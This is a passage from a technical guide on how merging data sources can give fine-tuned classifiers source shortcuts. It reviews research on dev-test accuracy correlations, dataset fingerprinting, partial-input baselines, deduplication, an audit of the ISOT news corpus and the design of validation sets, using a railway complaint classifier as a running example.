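Before Teney and colleagues' work, several large comparisons had reported that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rose together or showed no clear relationship. None had reported that one fell as the other rose. Teney and colleagues argue that researchers missed such cases because of how they picked their models.

Their main demonstration uses Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs, giving 1,000 models. For nearly every pretrained network, more epochs slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. To get a wider spread of results, they also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying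 on the same features. In these groups, as accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose and then fell.

They then plotted their own results the way an earlier study had, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and putting all ten pretrained networks on one chart. The inverse pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with about the same accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy at the new hospital. Fixing the number of epochs had removed the main source of the trade-off, and pooling the networks had let differences between seeds hide the rest. Comparing many architectures doesn't solve the problem, because different architectures often learn similar things.

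Some studies make the mistake harder to spot by keeping only the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data. Teney and colleagues point out that researchers then can't discover that some of the discarded models were more accurate on other data. An engineer who saves only the checkpoint with the best dev score has the same problem.

They also proved, for a simple linear model, that adding a misleading feature lowers the loss on familiar data and raises it on unfamiliar data, provided the feature's behaviour changes enough between the two. This is close to the condition on p_dev and p_test above. They don't estimate how common the inverse pattern is. Four of the five other datasets they tried showed it to some extent, though in one of the four, a set of yearbook portraits, the effect was small and appeared among the most accurate models. In the fifth, hospital readmission records, the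 two accuracies mostly rose together.

### Wrong labels can turn the correlation around

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified another way dev accuracy can rise while test accuracy falls. It requires wrong labels in the training data and a model trained until it fits all of them.

A model can't fit a mislabeled example with a rule based on the text's content. If someone has labeled a thank-you note as a complaint, the model can fit that label only by using some other detail in the text, such as the sender's name or an odd line break. Using these details has little effect on dev accuracy, but the model now gives weight to many features that have nothing to do with complaints. When those features change in a new setting, its predictions change too.

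Sanyal and colleagues tested this by training more than 400 image networks, with different sizes and settings, on satellite images in which the geographic region was correlated with the kind of object shown. When half the labels were subject to noise, among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, those with higher dev accuracy tended to have lower test accuracy. Without the noise, the two accuracies rose together, even though the misleading link with region was still there. With noisy labels, they also rose together, but less strongly, when the researchers prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early, using smaller networks or regularising more strongly.

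In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels, and fitting them all makes the model use more of the irrelevant features.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a misleading correlation reversed the relationship in their image datasets only when there was also label noise. A larger or better-tuned network usually learns both the content and the shortcut better, and the benefit of learning the content can outweigh the harm from the shortcut. The experiments in the previous section varied different things, so their inverse patterns, which appeared without anyone adding wrong labels, don't necessarily contradict this finding. The evidence from Sanyal and colleagues comes from images and simulations, so it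 is still unclear how much label noise would reverse the relationship in a fine-tuned language model. The railway company still has reason to check how carefully the forum posts were labelled, because a source can bring in bad labels along with its house style.

### When the two accuracies rise together

The positive relationship can be very strong. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data, using a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models trained on one standard benchmark and tested on a close re-creation of it, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation. A line explained less of the variation for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places (88% for pretrained models and 54% for the rest). It did not fit the results on Camelyon17, where models with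 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one.

Results on text are also mixed. *GLUE-X* (2022), a collection of unfamiliar test sets for common language tasks, found a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for language models overall. But the relationship was extremely weak on two tasks that involve deciding whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) fine-tuned 19 models and identified the most robust one for each pair of training and test sets. On some pairs, accuracy was above 90% on familiar data and similar on unfamiliar data. On others, even the most robust model was much less accurate on unfamiliar data, dropping from 91% to 60% in one case.

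One model can do both. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models on 128 examples of natural language inference, kept the checkpoints with the best familiar accuracy, and tested them on seven other datasets. These are the results for their two largest models after training on SNLI, where guessing gets 50%:

| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MultiNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
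|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

Choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data would mean choosing OLMo 2, which scores 20 points higher than OPT on PAWS but 16 points lower on SciTail. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether scoring higher on one unfamiliar dataset than familiar accuracy would predict went with doing the same on another. The relationship was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the pattern varied by model.

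The formula may explain why both findings are common. Improving the content rule raises both scores, because c appears in both, but relying more on the source can raise dev accuracy and lower test accuracy. Test accuracy therefore rises with dev accuracy when models differ mainly in how well they have learned the task. It falls as dev accuracy rises when they differ mainly in how much they rely on a cue that fails on the test set. Many real comparisons involve both kinds of difference. Suppose the railway company switches to a larger model whose content rule is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, but which labels a fifth of the messages by source. Dev accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and test accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Without the shortcut, test accuracy would have been 90%.

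So a rising line doesn't prove that shortcuts are harmless, though some researchers think people have read it that way. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a change in the data exposes a model's reliance on misleading features. When those conditions hold, the rising line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still had the line, so they infer that those benchmarks don't test for misleading features.

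Accuracy on familiar data and test accuracy can also rise together over a whole test set but move in opposite directions on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, evaluated 710 language models on 52,823 online comments labelled toxic or not. Over all the comments, models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do better. But an automated search found about 25,000 comments on which those models tended to do worse. Any search for bad cases will find some, so they checked the selection on models they hadn't used to make it. The relationship stayed positive on comments picked at random and was almost absent on the comments that models most often got wrong, so the search hadn't simply collected the difficult ones.

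Grunenwald and colleagues found a smaller example. They inserted one actor's name mostly into positive film reviews and another's mostly into negative ones, then tested each review with no name added, with the matching name, and with the wrong name. On all three versions combined, the model trained the ordinary way scored 73.9%, compared with 70.4% for one trained with a strong penalty. On reviews with the wrong name, the ordinary model scored 57.4% and the penalised model 67.1%.

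A correlation that helps on the whole test set isn't misleading in any way that matters to the railway company if the company cares only about its overall error rate and the feedback page really does consist mostly of complaints. But it is misleading if the company also needs to find the questions and reports of lost umbrellas, or if the proportion of complaints later changes.

The positive findings are still useful for tuning. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that familiar data is enough for comparing models if better performance on it always goes with better performance on unfamiliar data. This is most plausible when the test set closely resembles the dev set, as with the re-created benchmark. Teney and colleagues suggest that as the data diverge, more of the features that helped in training become misleading, so the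 relationship weakens and may reverse, until eventually no model does well. They call this ordering informal and say that nobody can know in advance where a given task will fall in it.

The positive findings are less reliable for deciding whether to add a source. In their main experiments, Miller and colleagues drew all the training examples for each comparison from the same pool, but adding forum posts changes the pool. Their closest comparison is with models pretrained on outside images, which sometimes stayed on the same line and sometimes, as with the wildlife photographs, fell on a different one.

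## Checking the data sources before training

Two of the four conditions for harm depend only on the training data. The texts must reveal their source, and the source must predict the label. The railway company's engineer can check both before fine-tuning. Verma, who recommends several of the checks below, estimates that each takes a few minutes of processor time.

### Count the labels in each source

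The engineer can do this check without a model by counting how many texts in each source carry each label, then working out how well the source alone predicts the label. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because predicting from the source can't beat calling everything a complaint. *Balanced accuracy* is better. It averages the accuracy on complaints and the accuracy on everything else, so giving every text the same label scores 50%. Calling every post a complaint and every email something else scores 73%, because it gets 5,400 of the 6,400 complaints and 1,000 of the 1,600 other messages right. If the engineer had taken forum posts only from the complaints board, the same rule would score 93%.

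A result near 50% means that the source hardly helps to predict the label. If every source has only one label, the result is 100%, and the engineer needs different data, because a rule based on content and a rule based on source would give the same label for every example.

The count can miss differences within a source if the list of sources is too coarse. The forum may consist of six boards with different habits, and a downloaded dataset may itself combine several others. Repeating the count for anything else on record, such as the month of collection or the person who assigned the labels, can reveal differences that the list of sources misses.

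### Train a classifier to name the source

Next, the engineer tests whether a classifier can tell which dataset a text came from. The engineer replaces each text's label with the name of its dataset, trains the classifier on some of the texts, and tests it on the rest. Torralba and Efros introduced this test for image collections in 2011 as "Name That Dataset", and *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts it to text written by different language models.

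The classifier should get equal numbers of texts from each source, because otherwise it could score 75% by always answering "forum". The texts should also have the same label, so the engineer should use 1,000 complaints from the inbox and 1,000 from the forum. Otherwise, the classifier could pick out forum posts just because they are complaints. If accuracy stays above 50% after someone shuffles the dataset names, there is a mistake in the set-up.

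A language model can often tell apart sources that look alike. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compares C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web pages filtered in similar ways from the same public crawl. A small language model identified the right collection 88% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers who had studied examples beforehand.

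Mansour and Heckel then tried to remove the clues, training a new classifier each time:

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o mini, keeping the structure | 83% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o mini, avoiding lists and new paragraphs | 66% |
| Line breaks, bullets, numbering and extra spaces removed | 72% |
| Word counts only, ignoring order | 63% |

No single trait accounts for the result. Formatting matters a lot, but so do vocabulary and subject matter.

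A low score is reassuring only if the classifier is strong enough to detect differences between the sources. When Mansour and Heckel tried to tell DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's on one set of prompts, their small classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time, close to guessing. A much larger one, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was wrong only 30% of the time. The engineer should therefore use the model that the company plans to fine-tune, or a stronger one.

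The trained classifier can also sort messages from the feedback page, even without complaint labels. If it assigns nearly all of them to the forum, a source shortcut would probably affect the test score. It must assign every message to one of the two sources, though, so an assignment means little when their probabilities are similar.

### Hide the content

A third check is to train a model on information that shouldn't be enough to do the task, either metadata, such as the date or the file size, or part of the text. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure for partial text, which is to choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it. The railway's engineer might keep only the greeting and the footer.

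The baseline is the 73% from counting labels. If greetings and footers give about 73%, they probably reveal the source and little else. If they give 85%, they also help separate complaints from other messages within a source, perhaps because angry passengers leave out the greeting.

A high score can be more or less worrying, depending on what the model could see. Verma found that the headlines of news articles alone gave an F1 of 0.927 for detecting fake news, but a headline is part of the content, and a false one can be a fair reason for suspicion. The model's abilities also matter. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined language models that write out their reasoning and can often answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Their written reasoning used shallow cues in some cases, but in others it used facts or elimination. A small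 classifier trained from scratch has fewer such abilities, so its success is easier to interpret.

A low score doesn't show that the data is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues built a version of the inference benchmark SNLI with one code word in each of the two sentences. Neither word predicted the label alone, but the pair determined it. A model given only one sentence could therefore only guess, even though a model given both could label every example correctly without understanding either sentence. They found a milder case in the real data, where a BERT model given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although the noun would seldom help a person. In one example, adding "camera" led the model to correctly label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, probably because children in the training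 data tend to smile at cameras.

### Train on a few hundred examples

The engineer can also train a simple classifier on 100 texts, then 200, 400 and so on, and plot its score on the same held-out texts. On the news articles that Verma audited, after cleaning, the curve rose steeply:

| Training articles | F1 |
|---|---|
| 135 | 0.680 |
| 271 | 0.870 |
| 543 | 0.933 |
| 2,717 | 0.958 |
| 27,177 | 0.981 |

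The first figure is not that impressive, because calling every article fake would give an F1 of about 0.63. But the classifier reached 95% of its final score after 543 articles, and learning to judge whether a news story is true should take more than that.

Some tasks are easy to learn without a shortcut, so a steep curve doesn't prove that a dataset contains one. The railway's engineer can plot balanced accuracy against the number of training texts, with one curve for the emails alone and another for the merged data. If the merged curve levels off after 300 texts while the email curve is still climbing at 1,500, the merged data probably contain a cue that is easier to learn than the content of a complaint.

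### Search for copies across the split

Merging sources also makes leakage more likely. A passenger may email a complaint to the company and then paste it into the forum, and one copy may end up in the training data and the other in the evaluation data.

Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, found exact duplicates in 18 of 20 popular social media datasets. They found more in most of the datasets after replacing usernames and links with placeholders. To measure the effect of duplicates, they kept each test set fixed and removed copies of its posts from the training set. On a collection of 818 posts about rumours, F1 fell from 62.6 to 51.9 (out of 100), and then to 43.0 when they also removed near-duplicates. Scores on most of the other datasets barely changed.

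Exact copies are easy to find. For near-duplicates, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) first used a fast method called MinHash to find pairs of texts that share many short runs of words. It then counted a pair as duplicates if their edit similarity was above 0.8:

edit similarity = 1 − (number of edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

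Two 50-word messages that differ in nine words would qualify. Long footers and quoted replies can push unrelated forum posts over the threshold, so the engineer should read a sample of the matches before deleting anything. Matches with different labels are especially worth reading because they may show that the two sources define a complaint differently.

A dataset can contain a source shortcut even if removing duplicates barely changes the score. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* that 28.8% of the test images in a popular collection of brain scans had near-copies in the training set. Removing those images from the test set raised the average balanced accuracy of nine networks by 0.009. But the tumour-free scans came from one source and the scans with tumours from others, so a network could still score well by recognising the source.

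### Why an accurate source classifier isn't proof

If the engineer's source classifier is right 99% of the time, the text contains clues to its source that a model could use. A model trained to recognise complaints may still rely on something else. The source classifier learned house style because nothing else would lower its loss, but house style helps the complaint model only as far as it predicts complaints, and the content may predict them better. The transcripts from the two dementia studies were almost perfectly distinguishable, yet adding the second study still improved the test score.

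Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model uses a cue just because it is available. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once with both sentences and once with only the second. The model trained on only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for the model trained on both. The model trained on both could therefore have got most of its answers from the second sentence alone.

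They then picked examples that the partial model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. In one, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true. A model that ignored the first sentence would not change its answer. The full model was right on 76 to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes, and on 42% for the sixth, from "neither" to "follows". A word-based classifier that saw both sentences was right on 16% overall.

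So the full model mostly used the first sentence, even though it had an easy alternative. It scored below its usual 91%, which suggests the artifacts still had some influence, though the edited examples may also have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input tests "agnostic warning signs".

Looking inside the fine-tuned model doesn't settle the question either. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a network's internal activity. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task doesn't require it. Fomin's probe identified a text's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, but Fomin likewise doesn't treat this result as proof that the model's answers depend on the dataset.

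### The audit of the ISOT news corpus

Verma's September 2026 audit applied most of these checks to one dataset, the ISOT corpus. It contains 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. Counting the labels for each source would have immediately revealed the risk of a source shortcut, because every source has only one label.

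The metadata check gave the most extreme result. A classifier that saw only each article's subject field had an F1 of 1.000, because no subject appears in both classes. Real articles are filed under "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones under six other subjects, such as "left-news". The dates also help separate the classes, since 2,926 of the fake articles fall outside the period that the real ones cover.

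The text itself contains an obvious clue. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, usually in the opening line. There were also 6,251 duplicates, nearly all of them fake articles. With the subject and date left out, a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and pair of words, scored as follows:

| Further cleaning | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9935 |
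| Agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |

Verma also deleted the words with the largest weights. F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 words and still 0.926 without the top 1,000. The first words deleted included "said" and the days of the week, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty" (from photo credits), which are typical of websites. They also included "obama", "hillary" and "gop", so the classifier was using topic as well as house style.

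Cleaning away visible artifacts is therefore a poor way to make a source safe. The remaining text contains many weaker clues to the source, and a classifier can combine them. Mansour and Heckel found the same when they stripped the formatting from web pages. Cleaning can even make matters worse, because people can no longer see the difference between the sources but a model can still detect it. Removing the agency's name may still be worthwhile, since it is the easiest cue to learn. Verma ran the later tests only on cleaned articles, so the audit doesn't show whether cleaning made the classifiers more reliable elsewhere.

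### New topics and later dates

Verma next tested the classifiers on articles whose topics or dates differed from those in the training data. For the topic test, Verma trained them on one group of subjects, including American politics, and tested them on others. All the real articles in that test set came from "worldnews". For the date test, Verma trained them on earlier articles and tested them on later ones. Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the same articles.

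Both tests also lowered the share of fake articles from 46% in the random split to about 12%. This reduces F1 even if a classifier is just as good at telling fake articles from real ones. Verma therefore recalculated F1 after randomly discarding real test articles until the share was 46% again. ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random fake article a higher score than a random real one, also doesn't depend on the original share.

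| Test articles | Model | Validation F1 | Test F1 | Test F1, share matched | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Linear | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| Random split | DistilBERT | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.0000 |
| New topics | Linear | 0.993 | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.987 |
| New topics | DistilBERT | 0.9995 | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.965 |
| Later dates | Linear | 0.968 | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.9993 |
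| Later dates | DistilBERT | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.0000 |

On new topics, the linear classifier's F1 fell by 18 points, but matching the share of fake articles recovered almost 14 of them. The classifier did get worse, catching 95% of fake articles, down from 99%, and wrongly flagging 5.5% of real ones, up from about 0.6%. But the drop in F1 is much larger when real articles outnumber fake ones by more than seven to one, because false alarms then make up 30% of the articles it flags.

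Verma also reports that average precision, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs, fell by 5.2 points. Some of that fall comes from the lower share of fake articles, because average precision also depends on class balance, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains. Verma describes the fall as purely a loss of discrimination, but ROC-AUC fell by only 1.2 points.

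DistilBERT did better on the random split, but on new topics it flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. Its matched F1 of 0.689 is barely above the 0.63 it would have got by labelling every article fake. Its ROC-AUC was still 0.965, so it ranked most fake articles above most real ones, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Choosing a better cut-off would help, but that requires labelled articles on the new topics.

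DistilBERT's validation F1 did not indicate its poor test performance because the validation articles came from the training topics. In one run, validation F1 was 0.9995 and test F1 was 0.259. Across five seeds, they averaged 0.9999 and 0.26.

The topic test doesn't isolate a source shortcut, because the real test articles still came from Reuters and the fake ones from flagged outlets, so house style still predicted the right label. This may be why the linear classifier still did fairly well. DistilBERT may have learned that real articles were agency reports about American politics and then treated reports from elsewhere as fake, but Verma notes that the subject headings also differ in other ways, including publication and time of collection. The date test barely changed the publishers or the range of topics, and both models passed it easily, so splitting by date, a common way to make a test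 more realistic, would have missed the problem here.

### A different corpus

To break the link with the publishers, Verma trained all the models on the whole ISOT corpus and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by fact-checkers. ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing. No model was more accurate than calling every statement true, which would have been right 56% of the time.

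The result fits the idea that the models had learned to recognise publishers and topics, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415. Short claims are also hard to judge without looking anything up, so even a classifier trained on LIAR might not do well, and Verma does not report a score for one. Testing on full articles from other publishers would separate the effect of source from the effect of length.

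### When file properties predict pneumonia

A metadata cue can work on held-out training data and fail on the test set. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in a public collection of children's chest X-rays, using only file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation, with each fifth of the training images held out in turn. On the official test set, it was 0.496, no better than chance.

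Some researchers merge the official training and test images and split them again at random. Vangala and colleagues warn that this puts the same file-level signature on both sides of the split, so a model that relied on it could score well. They also trained a classifier to tell training images from official test images. Its ROC-AUC was 0.697 overall and 0.898 for healthy children, compared with 0.542 for telling their own training and validation sets apart. The official test images clearly differed from the training images, but the published records don't include a reason.

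None of this proves that an image network uses the cue. The networks take only pixels as input, not file sizes, so they could use the cue only if it also affected the pixels. The best network had a ROC-AUC of 0.974 on the official test set, where the file properties were useless, so it must have learned something else as well.

The brain scans gave the opposite result. File properties separated tumours from healthy scans with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 on the official test set, because the training and test images came from the same mixture of sources. A good score on that test set therefore doesn't show whether a network recognises tumours or sources. For the railway company, it would be useful to compare how well greetings and footers predict complaints in the shuffled dev set and in a few hundred labelled messages from the feedback page.

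## Choosing validation data that can reveal the problem

Checking the training data shows whether a source shortcut is possible, but not whether the fine-tuned model uses one. To find that out, the engineer needs a dev set on which a source shortcut scores worse than a content rule, and many dev sets don't meet this condition.

Suppose the model fine-tuned on emails and forum posts labels anything that looks like a forum post a complaint. On everything else, it uses a content rule that is right 80% of the time. These are its scores on four possible dev sets and on the test set:

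| Labelled data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tenth of the merged data (200 emails, 600 posts) | 87.5% |
| 200 emails | 80% |
| 200 chat messages from another railway, which look like neither source | 80% |
| 200 posts from another forum on the same software, half of them complaints | 50% |
| Test set (feedback page) | 50% |

Only accuracy on the posts from the other forum predicts the test score, because those posts look like the forum posts in the training data but half of them aren't complaints. The emails and chat messages never trigger the shortcut, and in the random split the shortcut is usually right.

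### A random split of the merged data

A random split takes no extra work and is often the default. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls this choice "training-domain validation". *Domain generalization* means making a model work on kinds of data it did not see in training. A random split is the right choice if the model will be used on the same mixture of sources, with the same share of complaints in each. Otherwise, the overall score can hide a source shortcut completely.

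The engineer can learn more from the same split by scoring each combination of source and label separately. The 600 forum posts in the dev set include about 540 complaints and 60 other messages. The model above gets all the complaints right and all the other messages wrong, which reveals the shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* used a similar method for question answering. It divided a validation set into questions that a known shortcut answers correctly and questions where it fails, then compared a model's accuracy on the two parts.

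Sixty posts give only a rough estimate. If the model's true accuracy on such posts is 50%, the measured accuracy could easily be 13 points too high or too low by chance. The engineer could set aside 200 instead, but the training data has only 600 to begin with, and setting aside more would leave fewer counterexamples to discourage the model from learning the shortcut. If every forum post were a complaint, there would be no counterexamples to set aside, and no way of scoring the random split would reveal the shortcut.

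### A dev set of target data only

A dev set of only emails stays the same whatever the engineer adds to the training data, so changes in dev accuracy can't come from a change in the dev set's mix of sources. Accuracy on this set shows whether adding the forum posts makes the model better or worse at emails. If the test set also contains only emails, the engineer needs little other validation data, because a shortcut that never affects predictions on emails won't lower test accuracy.

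Validating on the emails can reveal a source shortcut only if the shortcut changes the model's answers on them. This could happen if some passengers write in the forum's style, or if the model learned so much from footers that it learned too little about complaints. But when the test data resemble the auxiliary source, as the feedback page does, accuracy on emails can stay at 80% while test accuracy drops to 50%.

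Setting aside 200 emails for this dev set also removes a tenth of the scarce target data from training. At 80% accuracy, the resulting score is still uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way. The engineer can compare two models somewhat more precisely by counting the emails that only one of them gets right.

### A dev set from an unseen source

The engineer could instead collect labelled messages from a source that is in neither the training data nor the test set. *OoD-Bench* (2021) notes that this choice assumes that a model that does well on the unseen dev source will also do well on the test source. The two railway examples show that this assumption can easily fail, since the other forum and the other railway's chat messages are both unseen sources, but only the forum exposes the shortcut.

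*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* tested the assumption on question-answering models trained on SQuAD. It ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, then by how little they relied on five known shortcuts. It compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when they agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the shortcut ranking was above 0.8 for accuracy on TriviaQA and 0.70 for accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set. It was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, so an engineer would have learned less about shortcuts from either of them than from SQuAD's validation set.

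A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right choice of model either. NewsQA had a correlation of 0.75, but picking the model with the best NewsQA score could mean picking one that relied on shortcuts 23% more. A good dev source also isn't necessarily a good training source. TriviaQA was the best dataset for revealing shortcuts, but a model trained on it relied on them almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. The researchers suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions did badly because their formats are unusual, so scores on them depend more on how well a model handles the format than on whether it avoids shortcuts.

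The most informative unseen source is usually the test source itself. The company could label 400 more messages from the feedback page and use 200 as a dev set and the other 200 for the final estimate. Each decision the engineer bases on the dev set makes its score less trustworthy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* therefore allows only 20 evaluations on such a dev set per training method, one for each combination of settings, and doesn't allow using it to decide when to stop training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), an image study, found that using several test sources reduces the problem, since it is harder to fit the settings to all of them at once. The sample also has to be representative, because an unusually easy or hard subset gives a misleading score (*Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, a 2024 survey).

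### Large drops without a source shortcut

Accuracy often falls on an unseen source even when a source shortcut is impossible. Some of the clearest examples come from detectors of machine-written text. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) collected human texts from several domains, such as Wikipedia articles and research abstracts, and had language models write counterparts. They trained detectors on one domain and tested them on all the others.

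A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to detect machine-written text was nearly perfect on the domain it was trained on, with 100% accuracy on paper abstracts and 99.7% on Wikipedia when the machine author was ChatGPT. But when it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Reddit answers, with GPT-3.5 as the machine author, it did little better than guessing. ELECTRA, another pretrained model, scored 87.9% in the same test, though it was slightly worse than RoBERTa on familiar domains. A dev set from the training domain would therefore have favoured RoBERTa, the model that did worse on Reddit.

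Each of these detectors trained on roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts from a single domain, so the domain couldn't help predict the label. The detectors had presumably learned differences between human and machine writing that held only in that domain. Wang and colleagues also used LIME, a method for estimating which words influence a prediction, to examine detectors on the domains they were trained on. They found that the detectors used the general distribution of words and had not overfitted to artifacts of machine text.

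*M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), a larger collection from the same group, compares a random split with tests that held out one generator (the language model that wrote the machine texts), one language or one domain. The task in the first two rows below is to tell human from machine texts, and in the third it is to identify the writer as a person or one of six generators.

| Left out of training | Detector | Random split | Lowest | Highest |
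|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | RoBERTa | 99.3% | 60.3% (BLOOMZ) | 83.0% (ChatGPT) |
| One language | XLM-R | 94.5% | 52.7% (Bulgarian) | 94.4% (Urdu) |
| One domain | RoBERTa | 97.0% | 36.6% (paper abstracts) | 78.3% (student essays) |

BLOOMZ's texts are unlike those of the other generators. It was the hardest generator to detect when its texts were missing from training, but the easiest to identify when they were included. A low score in this table therefore doesn't mean that the texts are hard to classify.

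Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes. With GPT-4 left out, RoBERTa's accuracy was 79%, but it caught every GPT-4 text. All its mistakes were human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written, which made up about 29% of the texts it flagged. An engineer who saw only the 79% might collect more GPT-4 texts, when the detector needed to get better at recognising human ones.

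### The COLING 2025 shared task

A competition at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference, shows how badly a random split of merged data can mislead. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025) describe merging three English collections of human and machine texts, including M4GT-Bench. They removed repeated texts and randomly split the rest into 70% for training and 30% for the dev set. They took two further sets from other sources.

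As a baseline for the competitors, the organisers fine-tuned RoBERTa for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best dev score:

| Set | Sources | Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | The three training collections | 261,758 | 96.2% |
| Dev-test | Two other collections | 32,557 | 83.1% |
| Test | Five more collections | 73,941 | 74.9% |

Accuracy on the random split was 21 points higher than test accuracy, while accuracy on the dev-test set, which came from an unseen source, was 8 points higher. Results were almost the same in a multilingual version of the task, with 95.2% on the random split, 84.7% on the dev-test set and 74.7% on the test set.

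This is strong evidence against relying on the random split, but it isn't strong evidence that the model had learned a source shortcut. In the training data, 32% of the texts in one collection were machine-written, compared with 68% and 64% in the other two, so the source carried a little information about the label. The three collections consist of 25 smaller ones. Always guessing the most common label in each of the 25 would be right on 68% of the training texts, compared with 63% for calling every text machine-written. Most of the 96.2% accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the source.

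The counts don't rule out subtler source artifacts, because people often collect human and machine texts in different ways. M4GT-Bench therefore removed stray line breaks and reference marks from many human texts. Web crawling and file conversion had left these marks, and a detector could have learned to treat them as signs of a human author. It is also hard to separate artifacts from content in this task, since a writer's style is the evidence the detector is supposed to use.

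Accuracy on the separate test sources gives one hint of a shortcut. The baseline scored 92.2% on peer reviews, 72.1% on a mixed collection that included news and theses, 63.4% on essays from an English exam, and 62.0% on a collection that included edited machine texts. Machines wrote 95% of the main batch of student essays in the training data. A model that had learned to call essays machine-written would have wrongly flagged many of the human exam essays. But machines also wrote 83% of the peer reviews from one training source, and the model did well on new peer reviews. Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues suggest another explanation for the essay score, which is that native speakers wrote the human essays in the training data, while the exam candidates were writing in a second language. Scoring the human and machine essays separately would help test both explanations.

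One competing team's results suggest other causes too. Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), in *Team Unibuc*, fine-tuned the last layer of a small Qwen model and reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.966 on validation data but 0.830 on the test set. When they trained on all the data, without equalising the number of human and machine texts, the test score was only 0.778. The overall proportions of human and machine texts therefore seem to account for some of the drop in score. They also found that the machine texts in the test set were longer on average than those in the training set.

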